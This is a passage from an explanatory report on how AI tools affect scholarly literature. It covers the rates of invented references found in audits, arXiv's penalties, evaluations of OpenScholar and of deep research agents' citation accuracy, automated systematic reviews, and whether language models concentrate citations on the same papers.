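The rate in İlter's row depends heavily on whether you count references or papers. Only 0.14% of the references were fabricated, but 8% of the papers had at least one, because these surveys cite about 186 works each. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references were in two papers, so another 50 surveys could easily give a very different rate.

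An earlier version of İlter's study put the rate at 17%. It extracted the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text broke valid identifiers, and it treated every broken identifier as a sign of fabrication. İlter later checked the authors' source files and found that none of the traceable "phantoms" was fake.

Citation-checking software still makes many mistakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had serious problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the other 71. The most lenient tool, HalluCiteChecker, wrongly flagged 20 of the 71 and missed 15 of the 33.

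A title search can also miss fakes that a person would catch. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the correct conference but an entirely wrong list of well-known authors. The researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. At the field's main conference, the number of confirmed hallucinated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

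A reasonable estimate for late 2025 is between one and four invented references per thousand, excluding SSRN, where the rate was much higher. At that rate, most readers will seldom click on an invented reference, but 1 or 2% of papers will contain at least one.

### NeurIPS and other AI conferences

The best-known cases come from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, published a table of 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the company scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found hallucinated citations in 51. Either count is about 1% of the papers scanned. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding fakes, but anyone can look up the references in its table.

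Peer reviewers missed these invented citations. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), three to five experts had reviewed each paper, and the NeurIPS board says it had told reviewers to flag hallucinations. But reviewers judge the argument and the experiments, and they have little reason to look up a reference with familiar names and a sensible title.

Rates in language-processing research seem higher. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with an invented citation at three conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025, the latest meeting. Naddaf and Quill put the share of papers with an invented citation at 2.6% in 2025, up from about 0.3% in 2024. In 2026, ACL, one of the three conferences, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after software flagged their references and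 people confirmed that the cited works didn't exist.

### arXiv's penalties

arXiv makes every author responsible for everything in a paper, including incorrect references that an AI tool produced. Its written rules allow for a warning or a suspension but don't set a length. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors could face a one-year ban for submitting clear evidence of unchecked AI output, as Research Information reports. Besides invented references, examples include a chatbot's comments left in the text. Tay points out that Dietterich announced this on X rather than on a formal arXiv page.

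arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gives the most detailed account of the penalties in CERN Courier (2026). Suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". After the one-year suspension, the author can ask for reinstatement, but in some cases must first submit work that has passed peer review elsewhere. Three such papers are usually enough to lift the restriction. These terms are milder than those in the original announcement, which Tay describes as requiring peer review for any later submission. Co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to be listed.

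The penalty gives authors a good reason to check their references, but arXiv can't apply it to everyone. If Zhao and colleagues are right, arXiv was receiving more than 100 fabricated references a day in August 2025. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at that scale. None of the large audits includes papers from after the announcement, so the ban's effect is still unknown.

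### What an invented reference does to belief

Suppose a paper says that night work disrupts sleep and cites an invented study of nurses. The reference is useless, but the reader's belief is still correct because plenty of real studies support the claim. If the paper instead says that melatonin halves insomnia among nurses within six weeks, and its only source is invented, the reader ends up believing a result that nobody has obtained.

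The NeurIPS board responded to GPTZero's findings by saying that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author may only have asked a model to format a half-remembered citation. Jessica, who quotes the statement in full, replies that references exist to support claims, so conferences should treat an invented reference, even an accidental one, like an invented experimental result.

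Jessica's position makes sense as a policy, because checking that a paper exists takes seconds and tolerating invented references encourages people to skip the check. But for most machine-learning papers, the board is closer to the truth about how these references affect readers' beliefs. The main results come from the papers' own experiments, which an invented reference in the introduction doesn't affect.

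A paper in the *International Dental Journal* on using ChatGPT to estimate carbon emissions in dental practices cited a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, listing it as published in *Nature*. Cabanac noticed the error, and the journal corrected the reference in March 2026. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the error came from a language model's suggestion and didn't affect the conclusions.

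An invented citation matters more in a review article, because the cited works are the review's evidence and readers rely on its account of them. Naddaf and Quill describe a proposal by the research ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini to treat invented citations in reviews as data fabrication when they directly support the findings. The *Lancet* audit found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 reviews, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, which may explain the difference.

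The audit's worst example was a 2025 cancer journal paper on a narrow question in urological surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. The invented references named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024. A surgeon reading the paper would conclude that specialists had recently published a lot of evidence on the question.

The audits don't report how many invented references support a claim that has no other evidence. Nine of İlter's 13 fakes were distortions of real papers, so readers might still find the original, but it may be about something else. One of the surveys cited ContrastiveMix as a method for understanding spoken language, while the paper of that name is about searching for information across languages.

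An invented reference should also lower a reader's trust in the rest of the paper. It shows that nobody checked that reference, and if a model also chose the real ones, some of them may not support the paper's claims. Dietterich goes further, arguing in a statement quoted by The Next Web that unchecked AI output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is too strong for a single fake reference introduced during formatting.

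Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Most readers of those papers therefore had no warning from publishers about the invented citations.

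## How accurate are AI-written literature reviews?

A tool that searches for papers before it writes invents few references, but to write an accurate review it must also find the relevant studies, copy their results correctly, cite sources that support its claims, and weigh conflicting studies. It can do one of these well and fail at another. Suppose five trials have tested melatonin in shift workers, and the two largest found no benefit. A review could accurately describe and cite only the three favorable trials and leave readers with a conclusion that the five trials together don't support.

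Most evaluations include only one or two of these tests, which is partly why some find that AI beats human experts while others find that half of its citations are faulty.

### How OpenScholar writes a review

The best-known evidence that AI can match experts comes from OpenScholar, a retrieval-augmented tool that researchers at Ai2, the University of Washington and elsewhere presented in *Nature* in February 2026. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the tool works. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), Asta's report generator grew out of this work.

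The system divides 45 million open-access papers into about 234 million passages of 250 words. Like Asta, it searches them by meaning, and it retrieves the 100 passages closest to the question. It also runs a keyword search, which favors highly cited papers, and a web search limited to academic sites. If a paper from the web search isn't open access, the system gets only the abstract.

A second model then ranks the passages by processing each one together with the question, which takes longer than the first search but gives a better estimate of relevance. The ranking also gives some weight to citation counts and allows at most three passages per paper. For questions that need several papers, the writing model starts with the top ten passages, roughly 2,500 words of source text that may come from only four papers.

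The writing model drafts an answer with citations, then writes up to three comments on the draft, such as a request for results from other kinds of experiments. If a comment identifies a gap, the model also writes a new search query, and the system retrieves more passages before the model revises the draft. Finally, the model checks that every claim that needs a source has one, and adds any missing citations. Finding a source for a sentence after writing it is a little risky, because the closest passage may not quite support the sentence.

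Asai and colleagues removed these steps one at a time and measured citation accuracy with a score called F1. It combines precision (P), the share of citations that support their sentence, with recall (R), the share of claims that have adequate support from their citations:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With GPT-4o as the writing model, OpenScholar scored 39.5 out of 100 on computer science questions. The score fell to 22.9 without the ranking step, 31.0 without the self-feedback step and 30.6 without the final citation check. With OpenScholar's own, much smaller model, removing self-feedback slightly raised the score, from 47.9 to 50.2. Ranking seems to matter most, and self-feedback may only help when the model is good enough to use it.

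### What the experts preferred

In a comparison with OpenScholar, 12 PhD students and postdocs wrote cited answers to 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine without using AI tools. They took 56 minutes per answer on average. Sixteen experts, including those 12, then compared the human and AI answers, though nobody judged their own. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar's small model 51% of the time and the human answers 37% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. When OpenScholar ran on GPT-4o, they preferred its answers to the human ones 70% of the time. They preferred GPT-4o's answers 32% of the time when it ran without search.

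An hour is a short time to answer a question that requires reading several papers, so the result shows that OpenScholar could beat an expert's quick answer, but not that it could beat a published review.

The AI answers were also longer, averaging 706 and 1,447 words for the two versions, compared with 424 for the human answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). But length probably wasn't the main reason people preferred them. When Asai and colleagues cut the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words for 50 of the questions, the experts rated them at least as good as the human answers 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length ones. The experts' comments suggest that coverage mattered more. In a sample of 59 explanations, 29% gave coverage as a reason and only 9% mentioned citations.

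The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, enough to read two answers but hardly enough to open the cited papers. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have judged the overall writing rather than checking facts and citations. The automatic scores are consistent with this. On these 108 questions, the GPT-4o version had a lower citation score than the small model (37.5 compared with 42.8), yet the experts preferred it far more often. The scoring may be too strict, because it doesn't credit a sentence for a citation attached to a neighboring sentence, but that applies to both versions.

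Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports that OpenScholar was also 6.1% more "correct" than GPT-4o and 5.5% more "correct" than PaperQA2, another tool for reviewing literature. These percentages are differences in points on a 100-point scale, on which OpenScholar's small model scored 51.1. Sixty percent of the score depends on whether the answer includes items that experts listed in advance, and 40% on its length, expertise, citations and excerpts. An answer could therefore include every listed item and still get a number wrong.

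The comparison with GPT-4o is also dated. Asai and colleagues used the May 2024 version without a search tool, while most chatbots can now search the web. The experiment is good evidence that search improves a model's answers, but it can't show whether OpenScholar is better than the chatbots researchers use in late 2026.

### Do the sources support the claims?

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether cited sources support the claims attached to them, which the OpenScholar experts mostly didn't check. Fourteen models searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software paired each claim with its source, and an AI judge decided whether the source supported it.

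For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. For the 11 proprietary models, more than 80% of the sources were on the right topic, but those sources supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 76.8%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 68.9%. GPT-5.2 reached 58.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.5% and GPT-5 Mini 38.9%. Some newer versions did worse than their predecessors, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 54.2% and GPT-5.4 at 47.7%. A reader who checks only that a cited page exists and looks relevant will usually not notice when it doesn't support the claim.

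The true rates of support are probably higher. The judge failed a claim if the source contradicted it, if the source didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure, so a failed claim isn't necessarily false. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the earlier ones could fail unfairly.

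The judge may not have been given the whole source either. When it checked whether a source was on topic, it got only 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't mention this limit for the fact check. If it applied there too, the judge would have missed most of what a scientific paper reports after its introduction, and many supported claims would have looked unsupported. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it.

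The sample also seems smaller than the paper suggests. The paper describes 130 questions, but it reports that models produced a cited report for shares of the questions such as 83.3% and 16.7%, which are impossible with 130 questions. All 14 reported shares are possible with 30. The researchers all work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had no model of its own in the test, so they have no obvious reason to favor one developer. However, a firm that advises businesses may benefit from a finding that AI reports need checking.

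### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many times two models could use their search tools. The table gives the percentage of claims that the cited source supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
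| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The paper reports an average drop of 42%, but this is 42 percentage points, the average of 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. Both models got worse fairly steadily, so there probably is a drop, but its size is much less certain. In the main test, where the proprietary models made 73 to 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than it scored in this test with any limit above two. The paper also doesn't report how many claims each percentage is based on.

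Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. That's plausible, but a report written after two searches may also make fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support. If longer reports have more uncited sentences between citations, the software's rule about earlier sentences could cause some of the decline too.

More citations don't guarantee working links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten models and agents, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent gave 113 links per question, and 18.5% of them didn't work. OpenAI's agent gave 41, of which 10.1% didn't work. Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell below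 1%. There is no equally simple tool for checking whether a working page supports a claim.

### Where deep research agents go wrong

An unsupported citation can mean that the model made the claim up, or that it took a real finding from one source and cited another. Readers need to know which happened, because an invented claim is much worse. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced these errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each system divides the work among agents. Searchers find and condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Information can get lost or altered each time one agent passes it to another.

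In reports that three AI agents wrote on 20 research questions, the cited sources adequately supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The systems failed for different reasons. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations, meaning claims that the agent's own material didn't support. In the rest of AI-Q's errors, the material did support the claim, but the agent had dropped a citation, cited only some of the sources, or used a note that had no citation.

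Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how much each system made up. AI-Q made up about 13% of the claims that needed a citation (41.3% × 31%), and MS-Agent about 8% (71.5% × 11%). MS-Agent seems to have made up less even though its citations were far worse, with some pointing to another agent's notes instead of the original source. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model, made up nearly 90%, often by attaching a precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

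The final step caused most of the errors that reached readers. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors started with the orchestrator. The researcher agent was less accurate, with mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's, but many of its mistakes never made it into the report.

Agents that worked on one document at a time made far fewer mistakes. MS-Agent used GPT-5 nano, a very small model, to summarize single pages, and only 0.9% of the sampled sentences had a mistake. When AI-Q summarized all the pages from a search together, the rate was 62%. This fits the earlier evidence that AI tools are more likely to overstate findings when they draw on many papers at once.

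Hirsch and colleagues tried to improve AI-Q by giving the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes. The share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a set of 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation worked about as well. Both gains are only slightly larger than the margin of error on each figure, so they may be partly due to chance. The study's AI judge also agreed exactly with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

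Before these changes, 87.6% of AI-Q's citations supported the sentence they were attached to. This figure isn't directly comparable with Onweller and colleagues' 39 to 77%, because Hirsch and colleagues checked citations against the text that the system had retrieved, while Onweller and colleagues downloaded the pages again. The 87.6% also excludes claims that have no citation. Readers who check the citations in such a report may therefore find that most are fine, even though about a third of the claims lack adequate support.

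### Automated systematic reviews

Systematic reviews are easier to check because each produces a list of studies and a set of numbers. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) reports the most impressive results so far, from a system called otto-SR. The system uses GPT-4.1 to choose studies and o3-mini to extract their data, according to *Otto-SR*, a librarian's guide on the UBC Wiki.

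On 32,357 search results from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the eligible studies (its sensitivity), compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. It rejected about the same share of ineligible studies (its specificity), at 97.9% compared with 98.1% for the researchers. Otto-SR also extracted 93.1% of data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for the researchers.

The original reviews' screening decisions counted as the right answers, so otto-SR couldn't have scored higher than the people who wrote those reviews. But it did better than other people who repeated their work. The standard for extraction was stronger because people who didn't know where each answer came from had settled the disagreements first.

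Other tests also suggest that human screeners miss many relevant studies. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models from 2024 or earlier on 23 reviews from Cochrane, a nonprofit network known for strict medical reviews. In a sample of 800 abstracts, the most sensitive model found every relevant one, while the best human result was 77.5%. On the full set of 119,695 search results, the best setups still found 75.6 to 100% of the relevant studies. However, only 0.4 to 9.6% of the abstracts they kept were relevant, so someone would have to check between 10 and 250 abstracts to find each relevant one.

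Accuracy also depends on the model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (August 2026) tested three older models on five reviews. When screening abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 found 77 to 89%. A model that finds 90% would still miss two studies in a review of 20, which could change the conclusion if one of them is large.

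These tests all start with search results that already contain the right studies. Finding those studies is much harder. *MetaSyn* (2026) tests systems on 422 cases from meta-analyses (papers that combine the numerical results of several studies) in *Nature*'s family of journals. One setup, which used a keyword search, found only 45.4% of the studies that the published analyses had included. Its screening accuracy was 96.2%, but accuracy includes correctly rejected papers. Since most search results are irrelevant, a system can score high while missing many of the studies it needs.

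*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, an October 2026 review of research on keeping medical guidelines up to date, similarly finds that language models can write search terms but can't yet search or screen reliably enough on their own for systematic reviews.

### How errors change a pooled result

Small extraction errors can have large effects. In its simplest form, a meta-analysis averages the studies' results and gives more weight to the more precise ones:

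pooled result = Σ(wᵢ × resultᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (standard error of study i)²

Suppose a review combines the Lisbon trial's nine-minute effect with another trial's one-minute effect. If both have a standard error of three minutes, they get equal weight and the pooled result is five minutes. If a tool miscopies the Lisbon trial's standard error as one minute, that trial gets nine times as much weight as the other, and the pooled result becomes 8.2 minutes. An accuracy score could count this as one error, the same as misreading the hospital's name, which wouldn't affect the pooled result.

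Extraction tools also seem weakest with numbers. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, found that GPT-4o was 84.4% accurate on one dataset, and 96.3% accurate after they adjusted their method. They concluded that their system could help a human reviewer extract text but couldn't replace one for numbers. A tool's accuracy on one review may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the next, especially if nobody has tuned it for that review.

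Cao and colleagues provide the best evidence on pooled results. They used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 found by the original reviewers, though some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. The pooled result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

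A small change in an estimate can move a result across the threshold for significance, so the three changed results don't necessarily mean that otto-SR made mistakes or corrected them. According to the longer abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, two people checked otto-SR's output before the final analysis. In a May 2026 conference abstract, Cao leaves out this check and describes the system's performance as "superhuman". Otto-SR may well be better than most people at screening and extraction, but the three changed results came from the system and its human checkers together, so they can't show what would have happened without the check.

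Outsiders have had little chance to test otto-SR, which its developers hadn't released to the public as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki. This seems to be a wider problem in the field. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, whose authors include Lai, Sousa-Pinto and Cao, found that studies of such tools reported good performance but rarely included safeguards that others could verify.

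Newer systems automate more of the process. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that runs from writing the search to calculating the pooled effect. *LUMEN* (2026) describes one that can complete a review for $19 to $29, but calls the result "a structured, auditable starting point" rather than a finished meta-analysis. Using several agents improved extraction but made screening worse, and the models that screened best on one dataset did badly on others. Research teams would therefore need to test a model on their own topic before relying on it.

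### Weighing studies that disagree

A reviewer has to decide which studies to trust and why they disagree, even when a formula can average their results. Cao and colleagues tested part of this by having otto-SR judge the risk of bias in 345 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its agreement with the reference judgments was 0.98 and 0.95 on two standard checklists, including one for randomized trials, and 0.74 on a third. This measure can be high when most studies get the same rating, so 0.98 may be less impressive than it looks. The checklists also cover one study at a time, so they don't test the comparisons between studies that a reviewer has to make.

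Deep research agents have no fixed rules for making that comparison. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) classified the mistakes they found in records of agents' work. One type is neglect of contradictions, in which an agent finds sources that disagree but relies on the first or most prominent one without checking it against the others. In the melatonin example, an agent that opened a favorable trial first might never mention the two large trials that found no effect.

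*MetaSyn* gives one measure of how often AI reviews reach the wrong overall answer. The setup that found 45.4% of the studies got the direction of the effect right in 59.3% of cases, which is only a little better than chance if the choice is between an increase and a decrease. This result doesn't show whether the errors came from poor judgment or missing evidence, because a system that found fewer than half of the studies may weigh them sensibly and still get the wrong answer.

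An AI-written review can have good citations and still draw poor conclusions. Claude models did best when Onweller and colleagues tested individual claims, but later Claude models did worse than OpenAI's when Singha Roy and colleagues scored whole conclusions. The two studies used different model versions and questions, so they don't show that Claude is good at one task and bad at the other. Still, a reader who checks citations one at a time won't notice contrary evidence that the conclusion left out.

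## Do AI tools send everyone to the same papers?

If an AI tool leaves a relevant paper out of a review, a colleague who uses a different tool may still find it. That safeguard fails if different language models pick the same few papers from a larger relevant set, which researchers call citation monoculture. A whole field could then overlook the same work, even if every reference is real and supports its claim.

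### Eleven models and 120 papers

The most direct test is *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and classics. They then tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with 120 requests, half for a short literature review and half for a position piece. For each request, they drew 30 of the papers at random and told the model to cite at most ten.

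The researchers gave the models the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, reassigned the years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts. Normally, it is hard to tell whether a model picks a famous paper because of its fame or its content, since appealing papers also collect citations. With the signs of fame hidden, a consistent preference has to come mainly from the text. Because the panels were random, no paper could benefit from a high position in search results.

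Alemohammad and colleagues compared each model with random picking from the same panels. Under random picking, the 12 most-cited papers received 15.6% of all citations, more than the 10% they would get from an even spread, because some papers are picked more often by chance. Each model's 12 most-cited papers received a larger share, from 23.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 30.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each paper appeared in about 30 panels. Random picking cited every paper at least once, while each model left between 2 and 20 uncited.

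To see whether the models had the same favorites, the researchers calculated a preference for each paper:

preference = (times cited ÷ times shown) − rate expected from random picking

After correction for noise, two models' preferences correlated at 0.71 on average. The correlation was 0.77 to 0.83 for models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 for models from different companies, so switching from ChatGPT to Claude changes the selection of papers less than one might expect.

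This is still far from everyone citing the same papers, since even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 70% of its citations to the other 108. The effect also depends on how many of the available papers a model can cite. In pilot runs without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favoritism. In practice, there is usually room for only a small share of the candidates, since a search can return hundreds and the Asta reports that Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa collected cited only about 26 works each.

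### Would experts choose the same papers?

Eight experts in the field completed 53 of the requests, with the same panels and the same limit. Their 12 most-chosen papers received 18.9% of their picks, almost exactly the 18.7% expected from random picking on this smaller set. On the same requests, the models' most-chosen papers received 24.5 to 31.9% of picks. The experts only had to choose papers, while the models also had to write, but the models' picks were still concentrated on certain papers when the researchers asked for only a list.

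The comparison with experts is the weakest part of the study. One person completed 41 of the 53 requests, and someone hurrying through 41 lists of 30 abstracts might pick almost at random. Alemohammad and colleagues report that the result holds without this person, but that leaves only 12 requests. The finding that models share favorites doesn't depend on the experts, because it compares the models' picks with random picks.

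The models tended to favor papers about core methods and neglect those about applications. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was near the top of their shared preferences, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D was near the bottom. This preference could suit a general review of knowledge distillation but serve a researcher who works on 3D detection poorly.

The researchers also tested whether the preference came from wording the models had seen in training. They had models paraphrase all 120 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed. When they gave each title and abstract a different paper's invented author, year and place in the panels, the preference stayed with the text. The invented surnames did have a small effect, and a model might still recognize a paper from its ideas. The experiment therefore rules out visible signs of fame as the cause, but the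 models could still be favoring ideas that, in their training data, people tend to cite.

Consulting several models helps only a little, because mixing them dilutes only the preferences they don't share. Roughly,

excess overlap = S + I ÷ L

where S comes from the shared preferences, I from each model's own, and L is the number of models. Two reviews by the same model, written from different panels, had about 0.5 more papers in common than chance would predict. With an equal mix of all eleven models the excess was 0.36, so 72% of it remained. The best mix that the researchers could find kept 55%, and it did so by using only the three models with the weakest favoritism. Using the single best model kept 60%.

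### Eleven rounds of AI-written papers

Alemohammad and colleagues then simulated a literature that fills up with AI writing. In each of eleven rounds, a model wrote 120 reviews and position pieces, which the researchers added to the collection before drawing the next panels from it. They ran the simulation with eight models from OpenAI and Google, but excluded the Claude models because they kept exceeding the limit of ten citations.

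| Average across models | At the start | After eleven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the collection | 120 | 1,440 |
| Real papers in a panel of 30 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Chance that the model cites a real paper it sees | 33% | 63% |
| Real papers cited per request | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| Real papers' share of all citations | 100% | 15.6% |

By the end, the models were nearly twice as likely to cite a real paper when shown one as they had been at the start, but real papers received far fewer citations overall because they seldom appeared. Most models tended to cite real papers over generated ones. As real papers became rarer, each one competed with fewer other real papers in its panel, so its chance of being cited would rise even if the models' tendency stayed the same. A comparison within single rounds supports this explanation. With the most responsive model, each additional real paper in a panel lowered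 another real paper's chance of being cited by about 3 percentage points.

The simulation is probably better evidence about AI-written papers crowding out real ones than about monoculture. Citations never made a paper more likely to appear again, so popularity didn't reinforce itself as it does in a real search engine. The models also agreed much less about the generated papers (a correlation of 0.20) than about the real ones (0.68). That would be consistent with models having learned their preferences from the published literature, although there was also less to disagree about among the generated papers. If the generated papers were worse, the models were right to prefer the real ones.

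### When models know which papers are famous

Outside this experiment, models can often identify famous papers, and they tend to favour them. When Naser asked ten models for references without search, the references that existed had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in those fields.

Much of this happens because models memorize highly cited papers better. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 produce 100 computer science references from memory. The more citations a paper had, the more accurately the model reproduced its reference, and above roughly 1,200 citations it did so almost word for word. Even the references that models invent tend to credit well-known researchers.

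The same preference appears when models fill gaps in real papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citation sentences from 1,746 language-processing papers and had six models write replacements. On average, the models' references had been cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as the original ones. The gap was much smaller in sentences that criticized or contrasted with earlier work, where two models chose less-cited papers than the originals. These figures cover only references that matched a database record, as few as 39.5% for one model. This probably exaggerates the preference, since models are most likely to get obscure papers wrong.

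A tool with search doesn't have to rely on memory, but it may show the model each paper's journal and citation count. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ten candidate papers for each of 250 questions and asked for the best one. They then swapped authors, venues and citation counts between prestigious and less prestigious papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed their pick in 39.2% of cases. For GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the rate was 22 to 27%.

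Some of those changes may be chance, because a model at its default settings can give different answers to the same question. But random variation wouldn't produce the drop in picks for the most prestigious papers. They were 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the picks under their real details, but only 32.5% after the swap. The evidence is weaker for the leading models. When the researchers gave mid-ranking papers inflated credentials, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance would predict.

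Showing an AI model which papers other AI readers chose can have a much larger effect. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. In each of 1,000 runs, the model chose which papers to read in full. In half of the runs, it could also see how often earlier runs in the same group had chosen each paper. It chose 73 different papers across those runs and 90 across the others.

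In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers of middling appeal five fake earlier selections. Later runs chose these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% when they started at zero. Quality can't explain the difference, because the papers were the same. The effect matters most for systems in which several agents pass reading lists to one another. However, a count of earlier readers isn't the same signal as a citation count.

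The search step may affect which papers get cited more than the information the model is given about each paper. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated networks of papers written by AI agents. Recommending papers at random reduced the crowding around highly cited work more than hiding the citation information did. A tool like OpenScholar, which weighs citation counts in its search, may therefore narrow the choice of papers before the writing model receives any.

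### What the study of 41 million papers measured

A far larger study seems to show this narrowing across science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) analyzed 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. The abstract links AI adoption to a 4.63% contraction in the topics studied and 22% less engagement between scientists.

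However, the study counts papers that use AI as a research method, not researchers who use AI to find or read papers. Software identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total, from their titles and abstracts. The most common methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which classify data and images. A geologist who sorted rock samples with a support vector machine in 2005 would therefore count as an AI user, while a chemist who asks ChatGPT for a reading list wouldn't, unless the paper's title or abstract mentioned AI.

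To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a space where similar papers are close together, then measured the diameter of the region that a batch of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. This compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole now covers fewer topics. A method used in under 1% of papers could hardly have had that effect. The University of Chicago nevertheless wrote in its summary that AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics studied "overall".

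The 22% figure measures only how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other, which was less common when the earlier paper used AI. It doesn't measure how much scientists talk to each other, which may not have changed.

Hao and colleagues' main explanation is that AI methods work best where data are plentiful, so researchers who use them gather around the same data-rich problems. That could be true even if none of these researchers had ever read an AI summary. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also studied papers that adopt AI and found that they scored higher on novelty. Both studies offer at most indirect evidence about reading tools.

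### Evidence that AI tools widen reading

The best evidence on what researchers read suggests that AI tools don't send everyone to the same papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv to compare visitors who arrived from Bing with those from Google, before and after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Afterwards, Bing's visitors opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the papers they read were slightly newer and had fewer citations.

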